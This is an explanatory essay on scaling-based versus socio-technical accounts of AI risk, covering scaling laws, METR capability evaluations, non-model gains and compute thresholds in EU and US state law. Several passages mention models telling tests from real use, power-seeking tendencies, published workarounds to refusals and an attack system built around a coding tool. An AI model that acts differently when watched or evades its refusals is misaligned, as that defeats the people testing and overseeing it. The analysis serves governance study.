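# Scaling-based and socio-technical conceptions of AI risk in governance

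## What policy means by AI risk, and two pictures of where it comes from

In policy, AI risk means harm that artificial intelligence might cause and that laws, standards or public spending might prevent. It ranges from voice-cloning fraud and unfair loan decisions to help with building biological weapons and the loss of human control over machines. People who write rules for these dangers need some account of where they come from, because a legal duty has to apply to something specific, such as a kind of model, use or organisation.

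Current policy contains two accounts of where AI risk comes from. In the scaling-based conception, risk grows mainly with what models can do, which in turn grows with the computing power, data and training methods that go into them. In the socio-technical conception, risk arises from how a technical system interacts with people, organisations and institutions, so serious harm can come from a quite ordinary model.

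### Four meanings of "risk"

Two officials who agree that a chatbot "is a risk" may mean different things. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four uses of the word. A risk can be an unwanted event that may happen, such as a takeover by a power-seeking AI. It can be the cause of such an event, as when people call poor testing a risk. It can be a probability, such as a 5% risk that a model answers a question wrongly. Or it can be an expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. In Kasirzadeh's example, a medical chatbot gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

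The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, stays close to the last of these. Article 3 defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity, without fixing how to combine them. The obvious way is to multiply them, which matters for AI because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths then comes to one expected death, the same as one certain death. Someone who thinks the rare disaster deserves more attention, perhaps because a society could not recover from it, needs a measure that goes beyond expected harm. The international standard ISO 31000, which Kasirzadeh also cites, defines risk even more loosely as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which a company can apply to its own profits as easily as to public safety.

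All this assumes that someone knows the probabilities. Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies present uncertainties too deep to calculate, and that regulators in different fields share no single meaning of "risk-based". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments of advanced AI but largely leave the method open.

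For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments add no further AI-specific safeguards. The researchers treat such figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity with competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and states to move fast and cut corners. The ranking favours neither conception, because dangerous capabilities are a property of models and competitive dynamics are a behaviour of organisations.

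### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who plan for floods and earthquakes usually break risk into several parts. The glossary entry *Disaster risk* (2017), from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. For a flood, the hazard is the rising river and the exposure is the number of people living on the plain. Vulnerability is how badly the water would hurt them, and capacity is the resources they have to cope with it.

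Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, carried this scheme over to AI in a short formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant. Its owners can lower the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, lower exposure by building far from towns, or lower vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. A longer version of the formula divides the product by the ability to cope. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a very powerful AI system, in which case the risk has no upper limit.

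Under the formula, the same model can pose different risks in different places. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing countries on factors that a test of the model alone would miss. For biological attacks, these include population health, emergency plans and stocks of medical countermeasures. For cyberattacks, they include how quickly organisations install security fixes.

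*The Missing Variable* (2025) objects that even the fuller equations leave something out. One of its targets is a later version by Hendrycks, which adds up the contributions of every hazardous event h:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

P(h) is the probability of the event. The objection is that no term in the sum represents the system's socio-technical attributes, meaning how staff, machine and organisation affect one another. The case below makes it easier to judge whether exposure and vulnerability can account for those attributes.

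Writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. "Vulnerability" is more confusing because it has two distinct meanings. In disaster studies, it means the susceptibility of people or a society to harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in its glossary as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. That report is a survey of the science, and more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The disaster-studies meaning is needed here.

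### Models, systems and the people around them

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, so that people can use it. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, while a narrow one might only rank search results or play chess. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because a competitor has released something better.

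The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The AI Act calls a developer that brings its product to market a "provider". Often one company trains a general-purpose model and another builds a product on it, so the chain has two developers.

### The same four questions, answered twice

The two conceptions are easiest to compare through their answers to the same questions.

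| Question | Scaling-based conception | Socio-technical conception |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the risk sit? | In the model and its abilities | In the whole arrangement of model, staff, organisation and rules |
| What makes it grow? | More capability, from more computing power, more data and better training | Wider use, heavier reliance, weaker checks, pressure to save money |
| When can anyone see it? | Largely before release, by testing the model | Largely in use, by watching what happens around the system |
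| Who can reduce it? | The few companies that build frontier models, and the governments that supervise them | Deployers, professional bodies, sector regulators and affected people, as well as developers |

The scaling-based answers support one another. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the resources that go into a model and its performance, and few companies can afford the largest training runs. If more capable models are more dangerous, a regulator can monitor those few companies and identify dangers before the models reach the public.

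The socio-technical answers start from safety engineering, where a component is safe or unsafe only in a particular context of use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that without such a context, claims about a component's safe performance are "merely technical artifice". A regulator who accepts this has far more settings to monitor, and can identify most of them only after somebody has bought the product.

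Testing before release has critics on both sides, for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Gandhi and colleagues argue that even accurate capability tests predict risk poorly, because so much depends on where and how people use the model. Better tests would address only the first concern.

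The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. This is weak support for the scaling-based answer to who can reduce the risk, because the survey's concept of responsibility combined who is able to act, who ought to act, and whose failure to act allows the harm. The experts could have named developers because they thought developers ought to bear the burden, without believing that developers are best placed to prevent the harm.

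### One hospital, two inspections

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads a nurse's notes on each arriving patient and suggests how urgent the case is. A software firm built it on another company's general-purpose model. Before the purchase, one nurse judged urgency and missed 4 of every 100 urgent patients. A second nurse checked the list and caught 3 of those 4, so the two nurses together missed 1 in 100.

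A model evaluator tests the assistant on thousands of old cases and finds that it misses 2 urgent patients in 100, half as many as the first nurse. The evaluator also tests whether the general-purpose model underneath could give a novice real help in making a toxin, and whether it would get round its restrictions if someone connected it to other software. It does neither, and the evaluator reports a low risk.

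Six months later, the hospital's safety officer reviews the ward. Managers had moved the second nurse elsewhere because the test results impressed them, so nobody now catches what the assistant misses. The evaluator made no mistake and the assistant is a better component, but the ward now misses 2 urgent patients in 100, twice as many as before.

In the disaster planners' terms, the hazard fell from 4 misses per 100 to 2, while vulnerability, the share of misses that nobody catches, rose from a quarter to all of them. The formula correctly gives 1 uncaught miss per 100 before the change (4 × 0.25) and 2 after it (2 × 1). But it leaves out the link between the factors, because vulnerability rose as a result of the hazard falling and the managers noticing. This is a fair case for the complaint in *The Missing Variable*, though it counts less against the formula as a description than against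 anyone who fills in one factor and assumes that the others will stay the same.

The safety officer would also miss some risks. Suppose the software firm swaps in a newer model that *could* guide a novice through making a toxin. Nothing on the ward changes, so nobody files an incident report. Only a test of the model would reveal the new ability, and the people it endangers may never visit that hospital. The remedies also differ, since the hospital can bring back its second nurse but cannot retrain the model.

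### Who tends to hold each view

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three groups describe AI risk, using one text from each. The texts are a warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, a manifesto from the investor Marc Andreessen calling for faster technical progress, and a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on how to do research with and for marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev examine each text's vision of the future, its picture of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and the room it leaves for human choice.

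MIRI's text is closest to the scaling-based conception because it locates the danger in what the machine will be able to do and proposes a global "off switch" for its development, though it discusses the goals of a future superintelligence more than computing power. DAIR's text is recognisably socio-technical. It argues that a technology's effects depend on who builds it, for whom and on what terms, and it treats declining to build it as a respectable choice. Andreessen fits neither conception. He believes in the technology's power as strongly as MIRI does, but he concludes that the danger is regulation.

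Three texts cannot show how common any of these views is, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. Manifestos are also written to mark differences from other views. Government bodies look more mixed, even in the same study. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the 2023 US executive order on AI for equating the scale of computation with danger and playing down socio-technical risk, but they find that Britain's AI Security Institute works both on catastrophic risks from frontier models and on bias and societal resilience.

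A much larger study reached a similar result. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 conference papers into AI safety, which they associate with control of powerful systems, and AI ethics, which they associate with fairness and accountability. These categories only partly match the two conceptions. They found that 83.1% of co-author collaborations stayed within one field and only 9.5% of papers mixed the two vocabularies, yet 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used both. The 51% figure is probably too high, because the keyword method labels work as mixed too easily, but it suggests that many researchers switch vocabularies between papers, though they seldom combine them in one.

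### Combinations, and a contrast that is easy to confuse with this one

Many authors hold both views. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about threats to humanity's survival, a subject that usually goes with the scaling-based conception, but the same paper calls safety an emergent property of a complex socio-technical system. Bengio and colleagues confine their report to risks at the frontier of capability, then conclude that the social impact of any given level of capability depends on how and where people deploy it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes it, has separate headings for endogenous risks, application risks and derivative risks. These are roughly the risks inside the technology, in its use and following from its use. The AI Act grades applications by risk and has a further category for risks specific to the most capable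 models.

Agreement of this kind is easier to reach in a preamble than in the clauses that specify who must do what and when, because each duty needs a trigger. A law can contain both kinds of trigger, as the AI Act does, but its drafters must still decide which one applies to each danger.

The two conceptions differ over the source of harm, whereas the familiar public dispute over long-term and present harms concerns timing and severity. Kasirzadeh illustrates that dispute with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 contrasted his own fears for humanity with the concerns of Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Harm that comes from capability is not confined to the future, since Bengio and colleagues report that attackers already use capable AI tools in cyberattacks. The socio-technical conception also covers large future harms. Kasirzadeh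 argues that many modest disruptions could wear down institutions until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) concludes from such continuities that a field concerned only with future catastrophes shuts out the people who know most about preventing harm today.

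## The argument that risk grows with scale

Almost nobody disputes that a more capable model could do more damage. People who hold the scaling-based conception add that governments can foresee the danger by watching computing power, and can deal with it before a model reaches the public. That addition depends on four premises:

1. More training compute and more data predictably lower a model's prediction error.
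2. Lower prediction error brings more capability.
3. More capability raises the worst harm that a model could cause or help someone to cause.
4. The developer can see that harm coming and limit it before release.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Any one of the four premises can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

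### From computing power to prediction error

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across a huge body of text. The training program computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of these values is the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

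In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a scaling law to their experiments. In simplified form it reads:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token. Ten times the compute would lower that loss to about 1.78 and raise the typical probability to about 17%.

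These gains are small for the money, but companies could count on them. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this predictability helped regulators as well as investors. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so a government that tracked both would know which companies were about to produce a stronger model, and roughly how much stronger.

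The 2020 figures are out of date, because Kaplan and colleagues studied models far smaller than today's and later researchers revised the best balance between model size and the amount of data. Data may also run short. In January 2025, Caputo cited an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of text in the world, twenty times the roughly 15 trillion that leading models were then trained on. If model size grows in step with data, as the later scaling research recommends, compute grows with the square of the data, so the text would run out after roughly a 400-fold increase in compute.

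Since late 2024, developers have put a growing share of their resources into training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This produced "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Reinforcement learning does not minimize next-token prediction loss, so the 2020 scaling law does not predict its results. The first premise still holds for pretraining, but pretraining accounts for a smaller share of progress than it once did.

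### From prediction error to capability

A low loss is a concern only because of the abilities it may indicate. Caputo reports that loss tracks practical ability reasonably well across many tasks, though models have sometimes shown abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers dispute how suddenly those appeared. Measuring capability directly is a better way to see how fast it is growing than relying on loss.

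The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On data from September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among earlier models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

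A small experiment gives some idea of what a difference in index points means in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had participants spend eight hours making a training program run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). It randomly assigned each participant to use Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which scores about 7.5 points lower on Epoch's index. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was one pilot on one task, so the result should not be used as a general rule for converting index points into speed-ups.

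METR's better-known measure is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task and then fits a logistic curve to every model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-week horizon therefore has even odds of completing a task that would take a person a week, however long the model itself runs. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models have reached about that level, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

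The trend is much more certain than any single estimate. METR needs tasks that models fail, and it keeps running out of them. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported that some recent models lost up to 20% of their time horizon when it corrected a modelling mistake in March. Its November update added much longer tasks, yet Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still find that capabilities are getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

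Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

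Both measures also favour tasks that a program can mark. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. The models designed no new evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, although the newest came closer than those of a year before. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch's own office work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Neither measure tests for danger, so a regulator worried about biological weapons can learn from them only that models are getting better at many other things.

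The cause of the growth matters as much as its speed. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in both its index and METR's time horizon sped up during 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because both consist largely of checkable tasks, on which reinforcement learning works best. Still, if the acceleration is real, it came as pretraining was becoming less central.

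Research done by AI may now be a further source of growth. METR studied this at Anthropic with unusual access to internal data. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that this speed-up came from more research labour and that a shortage of compute did not prevent it. It adds that many new methods may work only at larger training scales. If so, compute is still the underlying limit. If not, a company could build a much more dangerous model with no more training compute than its last one.

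### Laws that lean on pretraining

Caputo argued early, in a 2025 essay, that nearly every major rule on frontier AI, in force or in draft, was based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capability. Compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, rest on this assumption. So do American export controls on advanced chips, since keeping chips from a rival does little good if the next advance comes from a better method.

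He uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest level of capability that companies can reach through pretraining alone. He reasoned that if the leading companies got stuck there, they would buy fewer chips, catching up would become cheaper, and many newcomers would reach the same level. Regulators would then face many companies trying different and less predictable ways forward. He recommends more transparency about what companies are doing, a search for new bottlenecks such as compute at run time, and more expert staff in government. Where there are too many companies to track, he suggests tracking the few promising methods instead.

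A few large companies still lead. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, of which OpenAI built ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Others follow closely. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, a level no model had reached before March. This is nearer to another possibility Caputo described, in which large companies find new things to scale, such as compute at run time, synthetic data and automated research. His essay is therefore more convincing about the limits of regulating by training compute than about which companies would lead. A regulator can still find the leading companies by looking for very large computing resources, but the size of a single training run is a poorer guide to what the resulting model can do.

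### Capability, tendency and access

Grey and Segerie (2025) state the third premise in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, as the claim that more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks. Their diagram shows risk rising with capability, though they explain that its curves are only illustrative. The premise does not depend on the curves. If a new model can do everything the old one could, and more, then the worst thing it can do is at least as bad as before. It is not necessarily worse, since a model that learns to prove harder theorems, for example, may be no more dangerous in the worst case.

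Expected harm also differs from the worst possible harm, because it depends on the model's tendencies and on access to the means of harm. Tendencies are what the model does when it could do several things, such as refusing a request or pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. The means of harm include a laboratory, money, or the passwords to a power station. In Grey and Segerie's own categories, misuse requires a capable model, a person with bad intentions and the means to act. Misalignment, where a system pursues aims that conflict with what people want, requires a capable model with a bad tendency and enough permissions to act on it. Their systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, do not require any single AI system to behave badly.

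A model's capabilities are easily confused with its tendencies. Grey and Segerie, for example, list power seeking among the "dangerous capabilities", but it is a tendency, and the matching capability is the ability to gain power. Some measures also reduce risk without making a model less capable. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, and a company that makes DNA to order can screen its customers.

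Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with making a toxin. The model complies with one request in ten, one person in fifty has a suitable laboratory, and one attempt in a hundred works. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.02 a year (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01). A newer, more capable model gives much better advice, so one attempt in ten works, but its developer has trained it to comply with only one request in a hundred. The expected number is still 0.02 a year, even though each attempt is ten times as likely to work.

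Now suppose that someone publishes a way around the refusals and both models answer everyone. The old model leads to one attack every five years, and the new one to two attacks every year. Capability determines how much harm follows once the other barriers fail, and a published workaround can defeat refusals in an afternoon. This is a good reason to give capability special attention, but not to infer risk directly from a capability score. A fuller estimate would also count the defenders who use the same model.

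### What a developer can know before release

The fourth premise requires the most of developers, and recent tests of Anthropic's strongest models show how hard it is to meet. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do, but did not find one. METR judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

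By September, even more of the evidence was coming from the company. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, and added a few tests of its own over ten business days. In observations dated 23 September and published in November, METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the text of both summaries before METR signed off on them. METR was free to state its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the estimate of doubled progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A developer may well know a good deal about its model before release, but regulators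 and the public have to take much of it on trust.

Release is also a late point to start oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. If these models are already speeding up research, they are having effects before release.

Another objection is that a model's abilities can still change after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position*, which examines non-model gains. These are increases in capability that come from something other than improvements to the base model (the trained model before anyone adds to it). The paper describes three kinds that exist now, which are inference, systems and asset gains, and three that may matter more later.

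| Gain | What it adds | Why a test before release may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | More compute at run time, for longer reasoning or many attempts | An attacker may spend more than the tester did, or use the extra compute to lift a weaker model |
| Systems | Tools, elaborate prompts, teams of AI agents, extra training for a narrow job | Outsiders keep inventing new combinations after release |
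| Assets | Classified data, government expertise, special hardware | The tester does not have them |
| Embodiment (later) | Sensors and motors, as in a robot | A false statement in a chat window can become a physical accident |
| Continual learning (later) | Knowledge that the model takes in while people use it | The model in use is no longer the one the developer tested |
| Diffusion (later) | Many systems in wide use, affecting one another | The effects belong to the whole and do not show up in a single model |

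Goemans and colleagues cite, as an example of inference gain, a technique that brought a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. A developer can add restrictions to a model it runs on its own computers, but it can do little about a copy on someone else's. If run-time compute narrows the gap between open-weight and restricted models, an attacker has less need to break into a restricted one.

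Systems gain, the capability added by building tools and software around a model, costs even less. Google's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Outside groups have since built similar systems. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Once somebody knows how to build such a system, the method spreads freely, whereas a company can keep a model's parameters secret. Goemans and colleagues add that most products built on frontier models do not extend what the models can do, so the problem is finding the few that do.

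Asset gain is the hardest to judge because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. But very few organisations hold classified pathogen data or undisclosed software flaws, and most that do are governments.

Goemans and colleagues propose many additions to pre-release testing. Developers could assess what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do at its limit. They could also retest released models whenever a new technique appears, and forecast how far a model's abilities will rise after release. Duties could also apply to firms whose products add a great deal to a base model, to companies as organisations, to the use of AI agents, and to cloud providers, which might notice a suspicious burst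 of run-time compute. Goemans and colleagues admit that privacy law, cost and the number of firms are obstacles to several of these proposals, and they add measures to help society withstand harm.

Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share its burden with others under such a scheme, though they say they want to supplement model testing rather than replace it. The paper's lack of measurements is a more serious weakness. Its examples show better benchmark scores and some real break-ins, but do not establish how often a non-model gain takes a model past a dangerous threshold. Goemans and colleagues call for research on this question.

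They also consider the reply that base models still set most of the limit on what a system can do, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Big Sleep and the other well-known agent systems used models at or near the frontier. Extra run-time compute did little for earlier models and became worthwhile only after reinforcement learning had made models better at using it. Complex systems also gain more from a strong base model than from a weak one. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores more than six points below Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of about half a year of progress at the recent rate, though it may have beaten Gemini 3 on some benchmarks.

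Goemans and colleagues answer that the best base models can remain the most capable while weaker models also improve, so that more people can reach a given level of danger. Both points can be true, and they affect the fourth premise differently. Testing the newest base model before release is a reasonable way to look for dangers that only that model could pose. But it does not cover an older model that someone may since have given better tools and far more run-time compute, so somebody would need a duty to test that model again.

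## Rules triggered by compute or capability

A duty to test or retest a model needs a rule about which models it covers. Legislators who accept the scaling-based conception have mostly chosen a threshold of training compute, because a developer can estimate compute before anyone has tested the model. The main alternative is a capability threshold, which triggers stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has a certain ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Governments mostly use compute thresholds, while companies mostly use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. In 2026, politicians and company leaders also began to propose limits on how fast developers may use one model to build the next.

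### Working out a model's training compute

For an ordinary language model, two numbers give a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

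Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25, the higher of the EU's two thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year, has roughly 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times that threshold. Neither model reaches 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws. The larger one would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach it.

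Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model well over it. The formula also covers only pretraining, so a developer has to add the compute it uses for reinforcement learning.

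### What the European lines trigger

The EU uses its lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The threshold appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, not in the AI Act. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category however much compute its developer used. Some small models could still reach the threshold, since one with a billion parameters would do so after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

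Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements, unless the model is classed as having systemic risk, a term the Act defines in its own way.

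Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the systemic-risk category. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer may contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission may also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

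The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Many of the Act's use-based rules, which depend on a system's purpose rather than its size, will take longer. A July amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement to December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). For well over a year, the Commission can therefore fine the developer of a very large model for skipping its tests, while the Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind a firm that uses AI to rank job applicants.

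Neither European figure had changed by the end of August 2026, though the Commission was under pressure to raise the higher one. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. By April the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments had urged. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

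### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American state law aimed specifically at advanced AI (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a policy framework. SB 53 drew on the group's report, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047.

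SB 53 covers developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the law is less tied to pretraining than its critics sometimes suggest. All of these developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

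Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that the original act had a similar compute threshold but also required that the training compute cost at least $100 million, and that it covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn by imitating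 a larger one. The amendment removed both the cost requirement and the coverage of distilled models, even though distillation is a well-known way to get advanced capability from a small training run.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which is very similar to the California and New York laws in scope and substance (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The one large addition is that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have experience in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. The law firm Clark Hill reports that disclosure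 and registration begin in January 2027 and audits in January 2028.

An audit of this kind can establish that a company did what the act and its own framework required, but not that the framework was good enough. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

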